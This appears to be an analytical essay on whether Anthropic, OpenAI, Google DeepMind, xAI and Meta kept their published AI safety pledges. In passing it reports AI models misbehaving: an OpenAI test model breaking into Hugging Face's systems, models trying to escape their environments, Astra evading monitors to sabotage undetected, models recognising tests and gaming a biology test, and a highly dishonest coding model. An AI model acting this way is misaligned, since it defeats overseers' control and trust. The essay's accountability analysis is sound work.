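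The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. But it does not support the idea that investors force companies to hide or abandon costly safety work.

Critics doubted that the delay would achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate came from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thought it was slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

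Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic may also have lost less of its technical lead to the delay than that comparison suggests. It could still lose customers and revenue because of the pause in releases.

Lifland was more positive about another Anthropic experiment, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimated that keeping this wait in place while AI took over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates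 are very uncertain, but they show why a short delay for every model can matter more than a longer one-time delay.

Other critics suspected that the pause was a public relations exercise. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that a whistleblower would come forward if Anthropic used the delay as cover for racing ahead. Another commenter pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work. The embedded evaluators could help settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish how it used its computing power before and during the delay.

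Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy itself. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will get its rivals to meet the same standard. Mowshowitz thinks that standard is still far too low, and that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself.

Amodei wrote that he still believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the condition is a belief held by Anthropic's leaders, and they have not said what evidence would change it. Similarly, outsiders may learn in January whether the delayed pretraining has started, but Amodei gave them no measure in his announcement for judging whether security and alignment had improved enough.

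## Safety pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have also changed or missed well-known safety pledges, including some that outsiders could easily check.

### OpenAI's 20 percent for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years.

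The pledge was numerical, but outsiders could not check it because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the team's share. It was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and later had 1,000, the pledge would still be 20 units, or 2 percent of the later supply.

In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained of a shortage of computing power when he resigned that month. OpenAI's leaders replied publicly but did not say how much the team had received.

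OpenAI disbanded the team the same month and said other groups would continue its research. In principle, the company could still keep the pledge by providing the promised amount before the July 2027 deadline, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it had. Putting a number on the pledge did little to protect it, because only OpenAI's leaders, and staff who had no power over those leaders, could see the figures.

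### Risks that OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among four kinds of risk the company would test for. OpenAI published a persuasion rating for major models such as GPT-4o, so outsiders could see whether it had run the tests. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI now closely tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

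"Measurable" here means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the policy therefore covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. A rule like this could make neglecting unmeasured risks official policy.

Persuasion is a poor example of such neglect, though, because OpenAI had been measuring it. The reason the company gave was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people to die or be gravely injured, or economic damage to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets Californian and European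 law and covers harmful manipulation.

The measurability rule mattered more for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI placed this ability in a second group, "research categories", which have no thresholds. Some of them needed more study before OpenAI could measure them rigorously, and it promised to work on measuring them.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before such models are used at large scale inside the company. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range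 autonomy, which it had no robust way to test.

The framework's list of required safeguards contains no such condition, although the adjacent description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible but strained. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. On OpenAI's reading, a company that lacks a test for one ability can also skip a safeguard against another. Of these cases, this one comes closest to neglect of an unmeasured risk, but escape explains it at least as well, because the disputed requirement applied to a model OpenAI wanted to launch.

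### Releases by rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders could check the announcement, but would have to rely on OpenAI for most of the other conditions.

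Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the old policy also allowed the release of a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. The new policy requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no maximum risk rating for release.

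OpenAI's clause on rivals is the most direct evidence of competition in any of these documents. It also limits the damage from competition, since OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But if several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards in turn and still claim to be slightly safer than the one before.

### Testing periods and the mission statement

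OpenAI's framework commits it to running tests but does not say how long they must take, so the reports that it had cut testing from months to days do not show that it broke a written pledge. The 2025 version also favours automated tests that suit frequent releases, with slower and deeper studies from time to time. A company can keep this kind of promise in a week. Outsiders can see from its published results that it ran the tests, but not what another month of testing would have found.

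The mission statement is an even weaker case. In earlier tax filings, OpenAI's nonprofit described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its filing for 2024 left out "safely" and said the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The change attracted attention partly because anyone can compare the two forms.

But OpenAI had used almost the same shorter wording in its public charter since 2018, so the new filing may only have matched the tax form to the charter. The 2025 framework also uses the shorter mission, followed immediately by a commitment to "safely developing and deploying" AI. A single word in a tax filing is easy to count, but it is very weak evidence of how a company behaves.

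### The pause in Astra's training

In August 2026, OpenAI had to consider the strictest rule in its framework for the first time. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025 and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

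Two events prompted the decision. In July, during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model's hacking ability, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Tests then suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

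- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
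- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run it had paused.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and stated that the safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Altman, quoted by Axios, said OpenAI paused because it had always said it would act if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety and alignment. Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had announced a pause, but not which training runs had stopped.

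The new monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to produce their output. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is too broad, because the figure applies only to the monitored part. If OpenAI used 300 of every 1,000 units of computing power for monitored work, the monitoring would need about 60 more. That is still a substantial amount, but it is largely unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023 for long-term research.

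The spending counts against the idea that companies always underfund safety work they cannot easily measure, but it came after a break-in that everyone could see. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs and tests that used tools. The break-in gave managers evidence they had not gotten from ordinary testing.

### How OpenAI released a Critical model

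A Critical rating does not prohibit release under OpenAI's framework. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk both during development and after release, and OpenAI decides whether they do. The company limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. It also reported better results than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol.
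- In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.

Six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It warned that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

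Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, but it stopped only part of that work. On a looser reading, the promise took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the rating, and by then OpenAI had specified stronger safeguards. The looser reading fits the wording of the promise, but it would mean OpenAI could finish most of its safeguards before the promise applied.

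Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. OpenAI, facing a similar choice, declared that its model did have the dangerous capability. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the declaration had milder consequences than the rule had suggested, because OpenAI could write the missing standard itself. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

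### The promised rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. The company had expected to update it before it had a Critical model, but released Astra before making the update. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

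OpenAI did publish parts of its new approach in two documents. The September document proposed structured safety documentation for each major training run. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Neither OpenAI document is a new version of the framework, so the April 2025 text appears to be the current one.

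A rewrite could easily be honest learning, because the old framework concentrates on what people might do with a released model and the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. If OpenAI has learned from Astra, it should now be able to state in the new text what a Critical safeguard has to achieve. If it removes the instruction to halt without an equally firm replacement, escape from the pledge will be the better explanation.

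In its report on Astra, OpenAI has meanwhile added provisional numerical limits for three new tests of the Critical level in biology, though it admits that setting them is difficult. On one test, in which the model predicts how mutations change a protein, the limit is 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI chose this limit after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI also retired an older biology test, partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test environment. Dropping the test was reasonable. The new limits are evidence against the idea that companies only remove figures that could restrict them. However, OpenAI expects to change these limits, and exceeding one would lead to a further judgement rather than an automatic halt.

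### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI promises in its framework that any employee can raise concerns about possible violations through an internal process, and that the company will investigate these concerns. Outsiders cannot check how well this works. In October 2026, a dispute over outside communication raised doubts about how free OpenAI's safety staff were to speak.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

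The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it more harshly against people whose conclusions it dislikes. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

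Five weeks later, OpenAI began a pilot in which METR and three other organisations assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for discussions with employees, publication and disputes. This formal access may give outsiders more information than informal contact did. The pilot doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, since a company could want either better security or tighter control over what evaluators hear.

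A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's staffing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Headcounts and a list of the team's duties before and after July would help resolve this, but safety frameworks don't include this information.

### Google DeepMind's late safety report

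In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. Outsiders can see whether a report exists, but they cannot say exactly when it is late because the promise had no deadline.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without such a report. It said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days later, but critics said it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

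The company's distinction has some logic, because a developer may learn from a limited trial before it writes a final report. But a model can cause harm whether or not its developer calls it experimental, and members of the public were already using this one. Neglect is a weak explanation for the delay, because people can easily see whether a report has been published. Pressure to release quickly is more plausible, although Google may also have believed that the promise did not yet apply.

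A later dispute was about when Google must retest a model. Its framework calls for new evaluations if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with an earlier 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gallagher, whose organisation monitors AI companies' policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further tests and found the update safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google may well have kept its promise to test, but outsiders had no results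 to confirm this for at least that week.

### xAI's deadline and its honesty limit

xAI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It published a draft that month, much of which consisted of placeholders, and said it would produce a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels. A fuller framework appeared in August, six months after the summit.

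Neither the difficulty of measurement nor cost explains xAI's delay well, because anyone could check whether it met the date, and writing a basic framework costs far less than strong security or a delayed launch. But nobody could penalise xAI for missing the date, and the benefit corporations that failed to file their reports suggest that the lack of a penalty is often enough to explain such failures.

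xAI also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report in August, but for the first six weeks outsiders had only an adviser's word that the tests had taken place.

xAI's August framework set a dishonesty limit of less than 50 percent on the MASK benchmark, which the company later dropped. According to Gallagher, about a week after the framework came out, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because people would use the model for coding. Gallagher replied that a model that can act on a computer may pose a greater risk of loss of control than one that only chats.

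A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. If that score came from 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be half or more. xAI could meet its precise promise by luck, or by training a model just enough to score below the limit. A better rule would require the score plus its margin of error to fall below the limit, and would state which models it covers before anyone sees their scores.

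Zhu found no published reason for xAI's decision to drop the limit, so it is hard to give the company credit for honest learning.

### Meta's rule for high-risk models

In Meta's first framework, the instruction for a model at the "high" risk level was "Do not release". The company would limit access to a small research team until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. In April 2026, Meta openly changed the instruction to "Deploy with mitigations".

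Outsiders could check the wording of the old rule, but not whether a model belonged in the high category, since Meta assigned the rating. The rule was less binding than it appeared, because Meta could have complied with it for years by rating each new model as moderate.

The old rule also allowed a release once safeguards had lowered the risk, so the practical difference between the two versions depends on how much risk may remain when Meta deploys a model. The new wording also changes the default from holding a model back to releasing it. This weakens the position of a safety team with doubts, even if both rules would lead to the same decision in most cases.

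Meta's change to one of the most prominent rules in the document was deliberate and openly recorded, so neglect cannot explain it. Escape and competition are both plausible explanations. Learning is also possible if Meta had found safeguards that made some high-risk models safe to release, but an outsider would need evidence that those safeguards work.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its voluntary commitments are the newest promises, and they have deadlines within weeks. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*.

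On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

It will be easy to see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year, but much harder to see whether the auditor has enough access or what happens if it finds a problem. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to check.

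Gallagher argued earlier in 2026 that auditing achieves little if companies write the standards, because they can write rules that are easy to pass. In American financial auditing, a separate nonprofit board writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as an opposing view, has argued that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. An independent technical body could in principle address both concerns, if it had the expertise and could revise its rules quickly.

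The Accord is voluntary and its first deadline is 31 December, so it is not yet evidence for any of the four explanations. If the companies hire auditors on time but give them little access, that would look like decoupling. It would be harder to accuse a company of decoupling if it gave its auditor access to unreleased models and let it publish criticism.

### Which pledges held

| Pledge | Could outsiders check it? | Did it hold? |
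|---|---|---|
| xAI: publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | No; only a draft on time |
| xAI: dishonesty below one in two on MASK | Yes, but its scope was disputed | Disputed, then dropped |
| OpenAI: track persuasion | Yes | Dropped and handled elsewhere |
| OpenAI: update the framework before a Critical model (an expectation) | Yes | No |
| Google: publish safety reports | Yes, but there was no deadline | Late by its critics' standard |
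| Google: test again after a major improvement | Partly | Disputed |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for a High cyber model | Partly | Disputed |
| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level | Partly | In part |
| Meta: do not release a high-risk model | Wording only | Replaced |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of secured compute | No | Reportedly not |
| OpenAI: investigate employees' concerns | No | Unknown |
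| Six companies: hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Yes | Not yet due |

None of the eleven older pledges in the table clearly held in full, including those that were easy to check. But journalists and watchdogs mostly report the pledges that are in trouble, so this doesn't show that companies break nearly all their promises. For example, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had frameworks by the February 2025 summit, but this attracted much less attention than xAI's delay.

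News coverage also distorts the comparison between promises that outsiders can check and promises they cannot, because outsiders are more likely to discover that a checkable promise was broken. Suppose companies make 100 promises of each kind and break ten of each. If outsiders discover eight of the broken checkable promises but only two of the others, four-fifths of the known failures will involve checkable promises, even though companies broke both kinds equally often.

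Six of the twelve rows concern OpenAI, and two of those come from the same few weeks in 2026. Several entries also depend on a disputed reading of a sentence, and the table is so small that changing the verdict on two or three of them would reverse any pattern in it. A fair comparison would have to start from complete lists of each company's promises, including those that nobody had a reason to write about.
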